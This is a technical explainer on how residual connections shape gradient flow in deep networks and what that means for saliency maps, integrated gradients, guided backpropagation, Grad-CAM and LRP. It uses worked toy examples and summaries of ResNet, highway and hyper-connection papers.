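# Residual connections, gradient flow and gradient-based explanations of neural networks

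## What a residual block is and what a gradient-based explanation computes

A residual connection, or skip connection, adds the input of a group of layers in a neural network to the output of those layers. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used residual connections to build image classifiers with up to 152 layers, called residual networks or ResNets. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a residual connection around each attention and feed-forward block.

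A gradient-based explanation is meant to show which parts of an input a network's output depended on. Like training, it uses derivatives passed backward from the output, layer by layer. In a residual network the derivatives also pass through the skip connections, and since 2018 researchers have suspected that these connections distort the explanations.

### The chain rule and long products

A network without skip connections computes its output one layer at a time. Write $h_0$ for the input and $h_l$ for the output of layer $l$. The Jacobian $J_l$ of a layer is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, and the chain rule makes the Jacobian of the whole network a product:

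$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_0} = J_L\,J_{L-1}\cdots J_1 .$$

Backpropagation evaluates this product from the output end. It starts with the derivative of a single number, which is the loss in training and a class score in an explanation, and multiplies by one Jacobian after another. If a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_l$ and then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, its Jacobian is $M_l W_l$, where $M_l$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off.

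Long products of matrices tend to shrink or grow for the same reason as long products of numbers. For example, $0.9^{50}$ is about 0.005 and $1.1^{50}$ is about 117. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) makes this argument precise for recurrent networks, which apply the same layer at each step of a sequence. If every Jacobian has norm at most some $\eta < 1$, the gradient $k$ steps back is at most $\eta^k$ times its starting size. The norm of each Jacobian depends on the weights and on the slope of the activation function. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in older networks, has a slope of at most 1/4, so ten sigmoid layers with weight matrices of norm 1 leave less than a millionth of the gradient. This shrinkage is called the vanishing gradient problem, and the corresponding growth is called the exploding gradient problem. Feed-forward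 networks have different weights in each layer, but the mechanism is the same. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues, 2025) relates both problems to the spectrum of the input–output Jacobian.

A long product of matrices can lose rank as well as size. Everett (2026) points out in *Transforming Rank* that multiplying by another matrix can lower the rank of a product but never raise it, so the gradients in a deep plain network come to span only a few directions. If only one direction remained, the input gradients of all the output scores would be multiples of one another. Everett measured networks at initialisation, and training may change these results.

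### The residual block

Textbook accounts often present skip connections as the cure for vanishing gradients. That was not the reason their inventors gave. He and colleagues had found that a plain 34-layer classifier did worse than a plain 18-layer one on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs (28.54% against 27.94% error), and that its error was higher on the training images too. Both networks had batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, and the gradients had healthy norms. The authors thought vanishing gradients an unlikely cause. Their remedy was to let each group of layers learn a correction to its input:

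$$y = x + f(x).$$

Here $f$ is the residual branch, which has two or three convolutional layers in the original design (a convolution applies the same small filter at every position of an image). If the best output for a block is $x$ itself, training only has to push the branch toward zero. With skip connections, the 34-layer network reached 25.03% error. The Jacobian of a block is $I + J_f$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J_f$ is the Jacobian of the branch. The Jacobian of a stack of blocks is the product of the blocks' Jacobians.

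The addition requires $x$ and $f(x)$ to have the same shape. When they do, the skip connection is an identity shortcut, which copies $x$ unchanged. At a few points, a ResNet halves the height and width of its feature maps (the grids of activations that convolutions produce) and increases the number of channels. He and colleagues tried both padding the copied input with zeros and using a projection shortcut, $y = W_s x + f(x)$, in which $W_s$ is a 1×1 convolution. A 1×1 convolution mixes the channels at a single position. With a stride of 2, it uses only every second row and column, so three quarters of the positions in $x$ never enter the skip connection and reach the output through the branch alone. With a projection shortcut, the Jacobian is $W_s + J_f$, with no identity term. Such blocks are rare. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) counts three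 in its ImageNet networks and two in those for CIFAR, a set of much smaller images.

Blocks also differ in the order of their layers. In the 2015 design a ReLU follows the addition, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + f(x))$, and the Jacobian becomes $M(I + J_f)$: the identity term survives only at units where the sum is positive. The 2016 paper moved normalisation and ReLU inside the branch, ahead of its convolutions, so that nothing acts on the sum and the Jacobian is exactly $I + J_f$. Transformers went through a similar change. The original transformer normalised the sum, whereas the standard design today, as Everett describes it, normalises only what enters the branch:

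$$h_l = h_{l-1} + W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function and the two matrices widen the signal and narrow it again.

### What the explanation methods compute

Let $S(x)$ be the score to explain. For a classifier this is usually the logit of one class, the number from which the final layer computes a probability. The simplest explanation is the input gradient,

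$$g_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the score changes with pixel value $x_i$. To show it as an image, a saliency map, one usually sums the absolute values over the colour channels. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the value it belongs to, $x_i\,\partial S/\partial x_i$.

A function of two inputs is enough to see both at work:

$$S(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

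It is a very small residual network in which $x_1$ reaches the output through both a skip connection and a branch. At the point (2, 1), the ReLU is on and the score is 2 + 3 = 5. The input gradient is (1 + 3, −3) = (4, −3), and gradient × input is (8, −3). The entries of gradient × input add up to the score, as in any ReLU network without additive constants (biases). At (1, 2), the ReLU is off, the score is 1, and both methods give (1, 0).

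The zero for $x_2$ there is an instance of a general weakness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ this function climbs from 0 to 1, yet at $x = 2$ it is flat, and the gradient assigns the input nothing. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the input:

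$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change. Integrated gradients always sum to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property called completeness. Computing them takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass itself. Let $y_i$ be the input to a ReLU and $R_i$ the gradient that arrives at it from above. The true derivative lets $R_i$ through wherever $y_i$ is positive. Guided backpropagation, in the notation of Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, also requires $R_i$ to be positive:

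$$T_i = \mathbb{1}[y_i > 0]\;\mathbb{1}[R_i > 0]\;R_i .$$

The pictures come out much cleaner. They are no longer pictures of a derivative.

Grad-CAM goes back only as far as a late convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient over each feature map $A^k$ of that layer and use the averages as weights:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

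with $Z$ the number of positions in the map. The result is coarse, 14×14 cells for the VGG-16 classifier. It also sidesteps much of the present subject, since a backward pass from the score to the output of a ResNet's last block crosses no skip connection. When Selvaraju and colleagues moved to shallower layers of a ResNet, the maps became much worse at telling classes apart as they reached layers with a different output size. The blocks with projection shortcuts sit at those places, but shallower layers also hold simpler features, and the observation alone cannot separate the two causes.

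Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score itself backward, under the name of relevance. In the form given by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, its basic rule gives unit $j$ the relevance

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{w_{ij}h_j}{\sum_k w_{ik}h_k}\,R_i ,$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, $w_{ij}$ its weight to unit $i$ in the layer above, and $R_i$ the relevance of that unit. Each unit above divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. The shares add up to one, so every layer's relevance sums to the same score, provided that one counts whatever falls to the biases. This is conservation. In a network of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small window), the basic rule gives exactly gradient × input, again if biases are absent. Most LRP variants in practical use depart from the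 basic rule, for instance by passing on positive contributions only, and for them the equality fails.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces the differences among these methods to choices their users rarely state, such as the baseline for integrated gradients or the conservation rule for LRP. The differences are large. The survey cites a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

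### An exact derivative

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so backpropagation handles the addition in a residual block exactly. The input gradient of a residual network is therefore the true derivative of the function the network computes. The exception is at the kink of a ReLU, where no derivative exists and software picks a value, but this also happens in networks without skip connections.

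Sundararajan and colleagues give the more general reason: gradients depend only on the function and not on how a network implements it. The toy network shows how far this goes. Since $x_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$, one can rewrite it with no skip connection at all:

$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

At the point (−2, −3), both versions have the input gradient (4, −3). Guided backpropagation gives (4, −3) for the version with the skip connection but (3, −3) for the version without it, because there the rule discards a gradient of −1 at the middle ReLU. The result of a modified backward rule can therefore depend on how the network is wired, even when the function, and so its derivative, is the same. The same authors show that LRP also violates this invariance.

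### Tests of faithfulness

An exact derivative can still be a poor explanation. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network's output depends on, and researchers test it by changing the input or the network.

The deletion test ranks the pixels by attribution, removes or scrambles the highest-ranking ones, and records how far the score falls. A faithful ranking should produce a steep fall. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranking pixels first, which should produce a steep rise. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out a flaw in both tests. An image with scrambled pixels resembles nothing in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone. They reported that they could not devise an empirical test that separated artefacts of the perturbation from faults of the network or of the explanation.

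Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, kept the image fixed and replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, from the top layer downward. An explanation that depends on what the network has learned should change. The input gradient and Grad-CAM did change, while guided backpropagation hardly did. Gradient × input and integrated gradients fell in between. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks had been randomized, although the signed rank correlation with the original map dropped to about zero almost immediately. The test is easy to pass, since even pure noise would pass if it varied with the weights.

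### Three meanings of "distort"

The claim that skip connections distort explanations can mean three different things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

It can refer to visible patterns in the saliency map, such as a regular grid or speckle, that correspond to nothing in the photograph. Nie and colleagues made a conjecture about such patterns in 2018, linking the grids in ResNet saliency maps to skip connections. These patterns may accurately represent the derivative. If a network is more sensitive to every second pixel, a correct map has to show that.

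It can also mean that the derivative is correct but poorly predicts the effect of a real change. In the toy network at (1, 2), the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is zero, yet lowering $x_2$ from 2 to 0 raises the score from 1 to 4. The ReLU in the branch causes this mismatch, and the skip connection does not contribute to it. Whether skip connections make such failures more or less common in deep networks is an empirical question, which deletion and insertion tests address most directly.

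Finally, it can mean that a modified backward rule divides credit wrongly where two branches meet. At an addition, a derivative passes unchanged into both routes, but relevance has to be split between them. At (2, 1) the skip connection contributes 2 to the score of 5 and the branch contributes 3. If the rule splits the relevance in that proportion, and then divides the branch's 3 between $x_1$ and $x_2$ by the basic LRP rule, the result is (8, −3), the same as gradient × input. If it copies the full 5 into both routes, as one would a derivative, the result is (15, −5), which sums to twice the score. An equal split, 2.5 to each route, gives (7.5, −2.5). This sums to 5 and so satisfies conservation, but it credits the skip connection with more than it contributed.

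## 2015–2016: the identity term in the backward pass

In 2015 the leading ImageNet classifiers had between 16 and 30 layers, and simply adding more layers made such networks worse. Two groups published remedies within months of each other, both using layers that can pass their input on unchanged.

### Deeper plain networks trained worse

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, put a gate on every unit:

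$$y = T(x)\odot H(x) + (1 - T(x))\odot x .$$

Here $H$ is an ordinary layer, $\odot$ multiplies unit by unit, and $T$ is a sigmoid with its own weights, so its values lie between 0 and 1. The layer behaves like $H$ where $T$ is close to 1 and copies its input where $T$ is close to 0, so its Jacobian there is close to $I$. The idea came from long short-term memory, a recurrent network with similar gates. Each gate starts with a negative bias. With a bias of −4, $T$ begins near 0.02, so every layer mostly copies its input until training changes the gate.

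Their fuller paper, *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), compares plain and highway networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Layers in both kinds had about 5,000 parameters each, and the authors tried 100 random training settings for each kind. Plain networks of 10 and 20 layers reached a mean training loss below 0.0001, but deeper ones did much worse. Highway networks of 50 and 100 layers did about as well as those of 10 and 20. At 100 layers, the highway network's loss was less than a hundredth of the plain network's.

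He and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, as on ImageNet, their plain deeper network did worse than the shallower one, with higher training and test error at 56 layers than at 20. They plotted these errors but did not give the values, and for a plain 110-layer network they reported only that the error was above 60%. With skip connections, test error fell with depth, from 8.75% at 20 layers to 6.97% at 56 and about 6.6% at 110.

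Neither overfitting nor a lack of capacity can explain the 56-layer network's higher training error. A 56-layer network could match the 20-layer network's error by reusing its trained layers and having the other 36 copy their input. Gradient descent did not find that solution or a better one.

The two groups disagreed about why deep plain networks were hard to train. Srivastava and colleagues, whose plain networks relied on careful initialisation, blamed poor propagation of activations and gradients. Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that explanation and conjectured that the convergence rate of deep plain networks falls exponentially with depth. Training their networks for three times as long did not remove the problem, and they left its cause open.

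*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) measured the effect in simplified networks, each trained ten times. Going from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss 3.54 times worse without skip connections and 1.51 times worse with them. However, the 44-layer network without skip connections would train only at a tenth of the learning rate used for the others. Some of the gap may therefore be due to slower training, since the comparison stopped after a fixed number of passes through the data.

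### From a product to a sum

Let $x_l$ be the input of block $l$ and $f_l$ its residual branch, with nothing acting on the sum, so that $x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$. If $J_l$ is the Jacobian of the branch, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial x_L}{\partial x_l} = (I + J_{L-1})(I + J_{L-2})\cdots(I + J_l).$$

For two blocks, the product $(I + J_2)(I + J_1)$ expands to $I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2J_1$. The first term corresponds to the path that skips both residual branches, the next two to the paths through one branch each, and the last to the path through both. With $L$ blocks there are $2^L$ such terms, one for each path through the network.

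In their 2016 paper, He and colleagues reached the same derivative from the forward pass. Applying the block equation repeatedly shows that the input of a late block is the input of an early one plus everything the branches in between have added:

$$x_L = x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1} f_i(x_i).$$

Differentiating the loss $E$ then gives

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_l} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_L}\left(I + \frac{\partial}{\partial x_l}\sum_{i=l}^{L-1} f_i(x_i)\right).$$

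The two forms are equal because later branches receive inputs that depend on $x_l$, so the derivative of the sum contains all the products of Jacobians. The sum form separates out the direct term, which carries the gradient from block $L$ to block $l$ without multiplying it by any weight matrix. This term remains even if all the weights are tiny, whereas a plain network with such weights has almost no gradient left after a few layers.

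Kaiming He and colleagues also argued that the second term is unlikely to cancel the first, because it would have to equal −1 for every example in a mini-batch, the group of training examples whose gradients are averaged in one step. This argument is about training, whereas a saliency map uses the gradient for a single image. A cancellation that would average out over a mini-batch can still affect the map.

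### Fifty blocks with one number each

A network with one unit per layer shows how much the identity term protects the gradient. Each Jacobian is then a single number, so the derivative through 50 layers or blocks is a product of 50 numbers.

| Network | Factor per layer or block | Derivative after 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, layer derivative 0.1 | 0.1 | $10^{-50}$ |
| Plain, layer derivative 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.005 |
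| Residual, branch derivative +0.1 | 1.1 | 117 |
| Residual, branch derivative −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.005 |
| Residual, branch derivatives alternating between +0.1 and −0.1 | 1.1 and 0.9 | 0.78 |

Derivatives of size 0.1 make the gradient vanish in the plain network, but not in the residual one if their signs are mixed. If each branch's derivative is equally likely to be positive or negative, about two thirds of such residual networks have an overall derivative between 0.43 and 1.42. The gradient vanishes only if the branches repeatedly cancel part of the skip connection's contribution. In a real network, which has matrices in place of numbers, they would also have to do so in the same direction.

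But this can happen, as the −0.1 row shows. In that row, the second term of the sum form is −0.995, which nearly cancels the identity, although no single branch is close to −1. A single block can also remove a direction completely if its branch subtracts exactly what the skip connection carries in that direction. The identity term makes vanishing gradients unlikely but not impossible, and it does nothing to prevent the growth in the +0.1 row.

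Small branches limit how much the gradient can grow or shrink across layers. If fifty branches each have a derivative of +0.02, the product of the fifty factors of 1.02 is about 2.7. If each derivative is −0.02, the product is about 0.36. Kaiming He and colleagues found that layers in trained residual networks had smaller outputs than layers in plain networks, and that the outputs were smaller in deeper residual networks. This is only indirect evidence that the derivatives are small. At the start of training, the designer has to make the branches small, as Srivastava and colleagues did with negative gate biases.

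Normalisation at the entrance to each branch has a similar effect. Suppose that each branch initially adds values of variance 1, uncorrelated with the sum so far. The input to block $l$ then has variance of about $l$, so normalising it divides both the input and the derivative of the branch by about $\sqrt{l}$. If the rest of the branch preserves the size of a gradient, block $l$ multiplies the expected squared gradient by about $1 + 1/l$, where the 1 comes from the identity term and guards against vanishing gradients. Over 50 blocks, the expected squared gradient grows about 51 times and the gradient's size about seven times. Without normalisation, the gradient would explode, because each block would double its expected square and its size would grow more than 30 million times over the 50 blocks.

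### Changing the skip connection

If the skip connection multiplies its input by a number $\lambda_l$, the direct term acquires the product of all these numbers:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_l} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_L}\left(\Big(\prod_{i=l}^{L-1}\lambda_i\Big) I + \frac{\partial}{\partial x_l}\sum_{i=l}^{L-1}\hat f_i(x_i)\right),$$

where $\hat f_i$ is the branch with the later factors absorbed into it. The product can vanish or explode just as in a plain network. He and colleagues tested this on ResNet-110, which has 54 blocks, by changing every skip connection in the same way. The table gives their median test error on CIFAR-10 over five runs. They counted anything above 20% as a failure. The gate $g$ is a sigmoid like the one in highway networks.

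| Skip connection carries | Branch adds | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $f(x)$ | 6.61% |
| nothing (plain network) | $f(x)$ | failed |
| $0.5x$ | $f(x)$ | failed |
| $0.5x$ | $0.5f(x)$ | 12.35% |
| $(1-g)x$, gate bias −6 | $g f(x)$ | 8.70% |
| $(1-g)x$, gate bias 0 | $f(x)$ | 12.86% |
| $(1-g)x$, gate bias −6 | $f(x)$ | 6.91% |
| 1×1 convolution of $x$ | $f(x)$ | 12.22% |
| $x$ with half its values randomly dropped | $f(x)$ | failed |

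The gated rows fit the formula well. With a bias of 0, the gate starts at 0.5 and the direct term through 54 blocks starts at about $6\times10^{-17}$. With a bias of −6, the direct term starts at 0.87 and the error is nearly that of the unmodified network. When the same gate also scales the branch, a bias of −6 keeps the skip connection open but almost shuts the branch off, which may be why that version did worse. That version failed altogether for biases from 0 to −5.

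A 1×1 convolution could learn to be the identity, and so could the gate that acts only on the skip connection. These networks can therefore represent everything the original can, yet their training error was higher, so Kaiming He and colleagues concluded that they were harder to optimise. The effect also depends on depth. The harm appeared in networks with 54 blocks, whereas in the 2015 experiments, a 34-layer ResNet with projection shortcuts in all of its 16 blocks did slightly better on ImageNet than one that used them only where the feature maps change size (24.19% against 24.52% error).

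The blocked gradient is an inference from the classification errors in the table. One row also shows that a network can learn with hardly any direct term. Halving both the skip connection and the branch leaves the direct term at $6\times10^{-17}$, but the network still reached 12.35% error, so its gradients must have travelled mostly through the branches.

### Where the clean derivation fails

In the original ResNets, the direct term of the gradient survives only at units that the ReLU leaves on after every block. If each ReLU turned off 1% of the units, independently of the other blocks, 58% of the direct term would survive 54 blocks but only 3.5% would survive 333, the number in a 1001-layer ResNet. In practice, He and colleagues found the ReLU harmless at moderate depth. The skip connection carries the output of an earlier ReLU, which is never negative, so the sum falls below zero only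 if the branch is strongly negative. In their 164-layer network, negative sums became less frequent after some training.

Moving normalisation and ReLU inside the branch accordingly made little difference to ResNet-110 (6.37% error against 6.61%) and a large one to the 1001-layer network (4.92% against 7.61%). The clear direct route explains only part of this gain. Moving only the ReLU clears the route just as well, but it hardly changed the error at 110 and 164 layers. The error fell only when batch normalisation moved too, and "Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks" attributes some of the improvement to a regularising effect of normalising every branch's input. Another variant kept the direct route clear but made ReLU the last step of the branch, so the branch could only add positive values, and the error of ResNet-110 rose to 7.84%.

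The derivation also fails at projection shortcuts, but He and colleagues expected no exponential effect from so few blocks. That is reasonable for the size of the gradient, but in a saliency map the gradient of every class score passes through those blocks before it reaches the pixels. An ImageNet ResNet also begins with a 7×7 convolution and a max-pooling layer, each with a stride of 2 and no skip connection. The gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels therefore has no identity term. The identity holds within each stage of constant feature-map size, but between stages the gradient passes through learned matrices.

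### Hyper-connections: the identity lost and restored

Transformers keep the same width throughout, so the clean derivation can run from the first block to the last. Every attention and feed-forward block adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. The original transformer, however, normalises the sum after each addition. If the stream and the branch output have equal variance and are uncorrelated, this multiplies both by $1/\sqrt{2}$, and after 50 additions the direct term is about $3\times10^{-8}$. Normalising only the branch's input avoids this, but Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hyper-Connections* that the features in successive deep layers then become very similar, so additional layers contribute little.

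Their alternative lets the network learn the strengths of its connections. It keeps $n$ parallel copies of the residual stream, the rows of a matrix $X_l$, and updates them by

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, f_l(A_l X_l).$$

The row vector $A_l$ mixes the streams into one input for the layer, the column vector $C_l$ distributes the layer's output among them, and the $n\times n$ matrix $B_l$ mixes the streams with one another. All three can depend on the input. At the start of training, $B_l$ is the identity and the network is equivalent to an ordinary residual network. In a language model with a billion parameters, a single stream with learned strengths had a slightly higher validation loss than the standard design (2.819 against 2.811), while four streams had a lower loss (2.781). A larger model with four streams, which used 1.3 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, converged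 1.8 times faster than its baseline. The wider stream requires extra memory traffic, which *Frac-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reduced by splitting the stream into parts instead of copying it.

Once training moves $B_l$ away from the identity, the direct term becomes the product of all the mixing matrices. Take two streams and

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

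If the gradient is equal in both streams, each layer multiplies it by 1.1, and 50 layers multiply it by 117, as in the scalar example. Zhu and colleagues saw no loss spikes in their billion-parameter experiments. However, *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a sudden rise in the loss at around step 12,000 and an unstable gradient norm at 27 billion parameters.

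The largest absolute row sum of the product of mixing matrices bounds how much the product can amplify the forward signal in any one stream, and the largest absolute column sum does the same for the gradient. The gain measured this way peaked at nearly 3,000, against 1 for an ordinary residual connection. These are worst cases for the direct term alone, and the model still beat the standard design on all eight benchmarks reported. The mixing matrices that caused the instability also accounted for 0.022 of the total 0.027 improvement in the loss, more than any other component.

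Xie and colleagues' remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, makes every $B_l$ doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and each row and column sums to 1. A product of such matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the bound holds at any depth. This only partly restores the identity. With two streams, and 0.9 on the diagonal of each $B_l$ and 0.1 off it, the average of the two streams' gradients passes through unchanged, but the difference between them is multiplied by 0.8 at each layer and falls to about 0.00001 of its original size after 50 layers.

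To obtain a doubly stochastic matrix, the method rescales columns and rows in turn, 20 times. With this constraint, the largest gain fell to about 1.6. Because the method rescales the rows last, the row sums are exact apart from rounding, but the column sums, which govern the gradient, are slightly off, so the largest gain must be a backward gain. Dandachi and Diggs-Galligan (2026), in *go-mHC*, note that this error accumulates with depth and construct matrices that satisfy the constraint exactly, though they tested them in a language model of only 30 million parameters. *oHC* (2026) instead uses rotations of four streams. A rotation preserves the length of every vector, including the differences between streams that a doubly stochastic matrix can shrink.

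The constrained model trained as stably as the baseline and finished with a loss 0.021 lower, but training took 6.7% longer. DeepSeek then adopted the design for its V4 models, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes. Constraining $B_l$ controls the direct term but doesn't limit the size of the branches. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) reports a 314-billion-parameter model with four constrained streams and a different limit on the entries of $C_l$. The DeepSeek design lets these entries rise to 2, and at Motif's scale the repeated amplification of layer outputs produced extreme activations. The company gradually lowered the limit from 2 to 1 during training.

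Trained networks may mix their streams very little. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that after an early phase the mixing matrices often stay close to the identity. Most of the signal and most of the interpretable features gather in one dominant stream, so the network behaves much like one with an ordinary residual connection.

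## 2016 onwards: how much gradient travels along short and long paths

A residual network with 54 blocks has $2^{54}$ paths from input to output, and its gradient is a sum with one term for each path. How much of the gradient comes from the shortest paths depends on how quickly the terms shrink as the paths get longer. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) measured this in a trained network and found that most of the gradient came from paths that were fairly short, though far from the shortest. If most of it had come from the path that takes every skip connection, a saliency map would show little of what the residual branches had computed.

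### Eight paths through three blocks

For three blocks, multiplying out the product of $(I + J)$ factors gives eight terms:

$$(I + J_3)(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = I + (J_1 + J_2 + J_3) + (J_2J_1 + J_3J_1 + J_3J_2) + J_3J_2J_1 .$$

A network with three residual blocks has one path of length 0, three of length 1, three of length 2 and one of length 3. With $L$ blocks, the number of paths of length $k$ is the binomial coefficient $\binom{L}{k}$.

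Veit and colleagues started from the forward pass. Substituting each block's output into the next gives

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\Big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)\Big).$$

They drew this as a tree with eight routes from $y_0$ to $y_3$ and proposed that a residual network behaves like an ensemble, a group of separate networks whose outputs are added or averaged. Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016) pointed out in *Wider or Deeper* that the formula has four terms and would split into eight only if the branches were linear. Since $f_2(a + b)$ generally differs from $f_2(a) + f_2(b)$, they counted $L + 1$ subnetworks in a network of $L$ blocks, not $2^L$.

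Two residual blocks with one unit each show that the derivative can be split among paths even when the output can't. Let $f_1(y) = y$ and $f_2(y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(y - 1.5)$, and let the input be 1. The first block outputs 1 + 1 = 2, so the second branch adds 0.5 and the network outputs 2.5. Neither 1 would have activated the ReLU by itself, so the 0.5 doesn't belong to any one path. Both branches have derivative 1, so each of the four paths contributes 1 to the total derivative of 4. However, the path that skips $f_1$ and passes through $f_2$ would have a derivative of 0 without the first branch, because the input to $f_2$ would be only 1, which is below the threshold of 1.5.

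Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derived a series for the forward pass. They multiplied every branch by a small number $\lambda$ and obtained

$$y_L = y_0 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(y_0) + \lambda^2\sum_{i<j} f_j'(y_0)\,f_i(y_0) + \dots$$

Each term with two blocks applies the derivative of the later branch to the output of the earlier one, rather than applying the two branches in succession. The terms beyond these involve higher derivatives. The proof uses a Taylor series, which fails if an earlier branch moves a ReLU's input across the kink at zero. In the two-block example with $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives 2 instead of 2.5.

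The eight-term expansion therefore gives the exact derivative at a given input, with each ReLU kept in the on or off state it had in the full forward pass. It does not split the network into eight smaller networks that can run separately.

### Deleting and reordering blocks

Most of Veit and colleagues' evidence for the ensemble view came from damaging trained networks. They trained a 110-layer network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, then removed one residual branch at a time, leaving its skip connection in place. The test error hardly changed, except at the blocks that shrink the feature maps, where it rose modestly. For comparison, they trained a plain 15-layer network in the style of VGG, with 128 channels in every layer so that they could remove any layer. Removing a single layer reduced this network's accuracy to chance. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet was about as robust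 as the one trained on CIFAR-10.

Error rose gradually as more branches were removed at once, from 6.1% in the intact network to around 20% with 10 of its 54 branches gone. With 20 gone, performance fell severely. Swapping randomly chosen pairs of blocks also raised the error smoothly as the new order departed further from the original. The authors interpreted the network as behaving like an ensemble, which would degrade in much the same way as it lost members. Half of the paths through a residual network remain when one branch is deleted, but a plain network has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

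The small effect of deleting a single layer, at least, has a simpler explanation. Kaiming He and colleagues had found that the layers of deep residual networks have small outputs, so removing one branch changes the next block's input only slightly. Removing a layer from a plain network gives the next layer a kind of input it has never received. The number of surviving paths also predicts the damage poorly. After ten deletions only one path in 1,024 survives (Veit and colleagues say roughly $10^{-6}$, apparently a slip), yet the network still classifies about 80% of the images correctly.

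### The paths that carry the gradient

Most paths in a 54-block network pass through about 27 residual branches, and more than 95% pass through 19 to 35. To measure how much gradient paths of each length carry, Veit and colleagues sampled individual paths. They ran a batch of training images forward through the whole trained network. In the backward pass, they sent the gradient only through the residual branch in $k$ randomly chosen blocks and only through the skip connection in the others. They recorded the norm of the gradient at the input, taking 1,000 measurements for each $k$.

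The gradient norm fell roughly exponentially with the number of branches on the path. Long paths are far more numerous, so each length's contribution is its average norm multiplied by the number of paths of that length. Paths through 5 to 17 branches contributed almost all of the total. Each branch has two convolutional layers, so these paths are 10 to 34 layers deep. They make up 0.45% of all paths in the network.

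A short calculation that is not in the paper reproduces this range. Suppose every branch multiplies the norm of a gradient by the same factor $r$. The paths of length $k$ then contribute $\binom{54}{k} r^k$, in units of what the all-skip path contributes. Dividing by the total over all lengths, which is $(1 + r)^{54}$, gives their share:

$$\frac{\binom{54}{k}\,r^k}{(1+r)^{54}} = \binom{54}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{54-k}, \qquad p = \frac{r}{1+r}.$$

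This is a binomial distribution. With $r = 0.25$, $p$ is 0.2, the mean length is 10.8 branches and the standard deviation is 2.9. The range within two standard deviations of the mean is about 5 to 17 branches, which holds 97.5% of the total. Although $r$ is chosen to fit the measurement, this single value sets both the centre and the width of the range, and both agree with the measurement.

In this calculation the all-skip path carries a share of $0.8^{54}$, or about 6 in a million, which is more than any other single path. Each of the 54 paths of length 1 has a quarter of its norm, each of the 1,431 paths of length 2 has a sixteenth, and so on. The combined share of all paths of a given length rises until the length reaches about 11, because the number of paths grows faster than their norms shrink, and then it falls. The nearly two quadrillion paths of length 27 together carry about a ninth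 of what the all-skip path carries.

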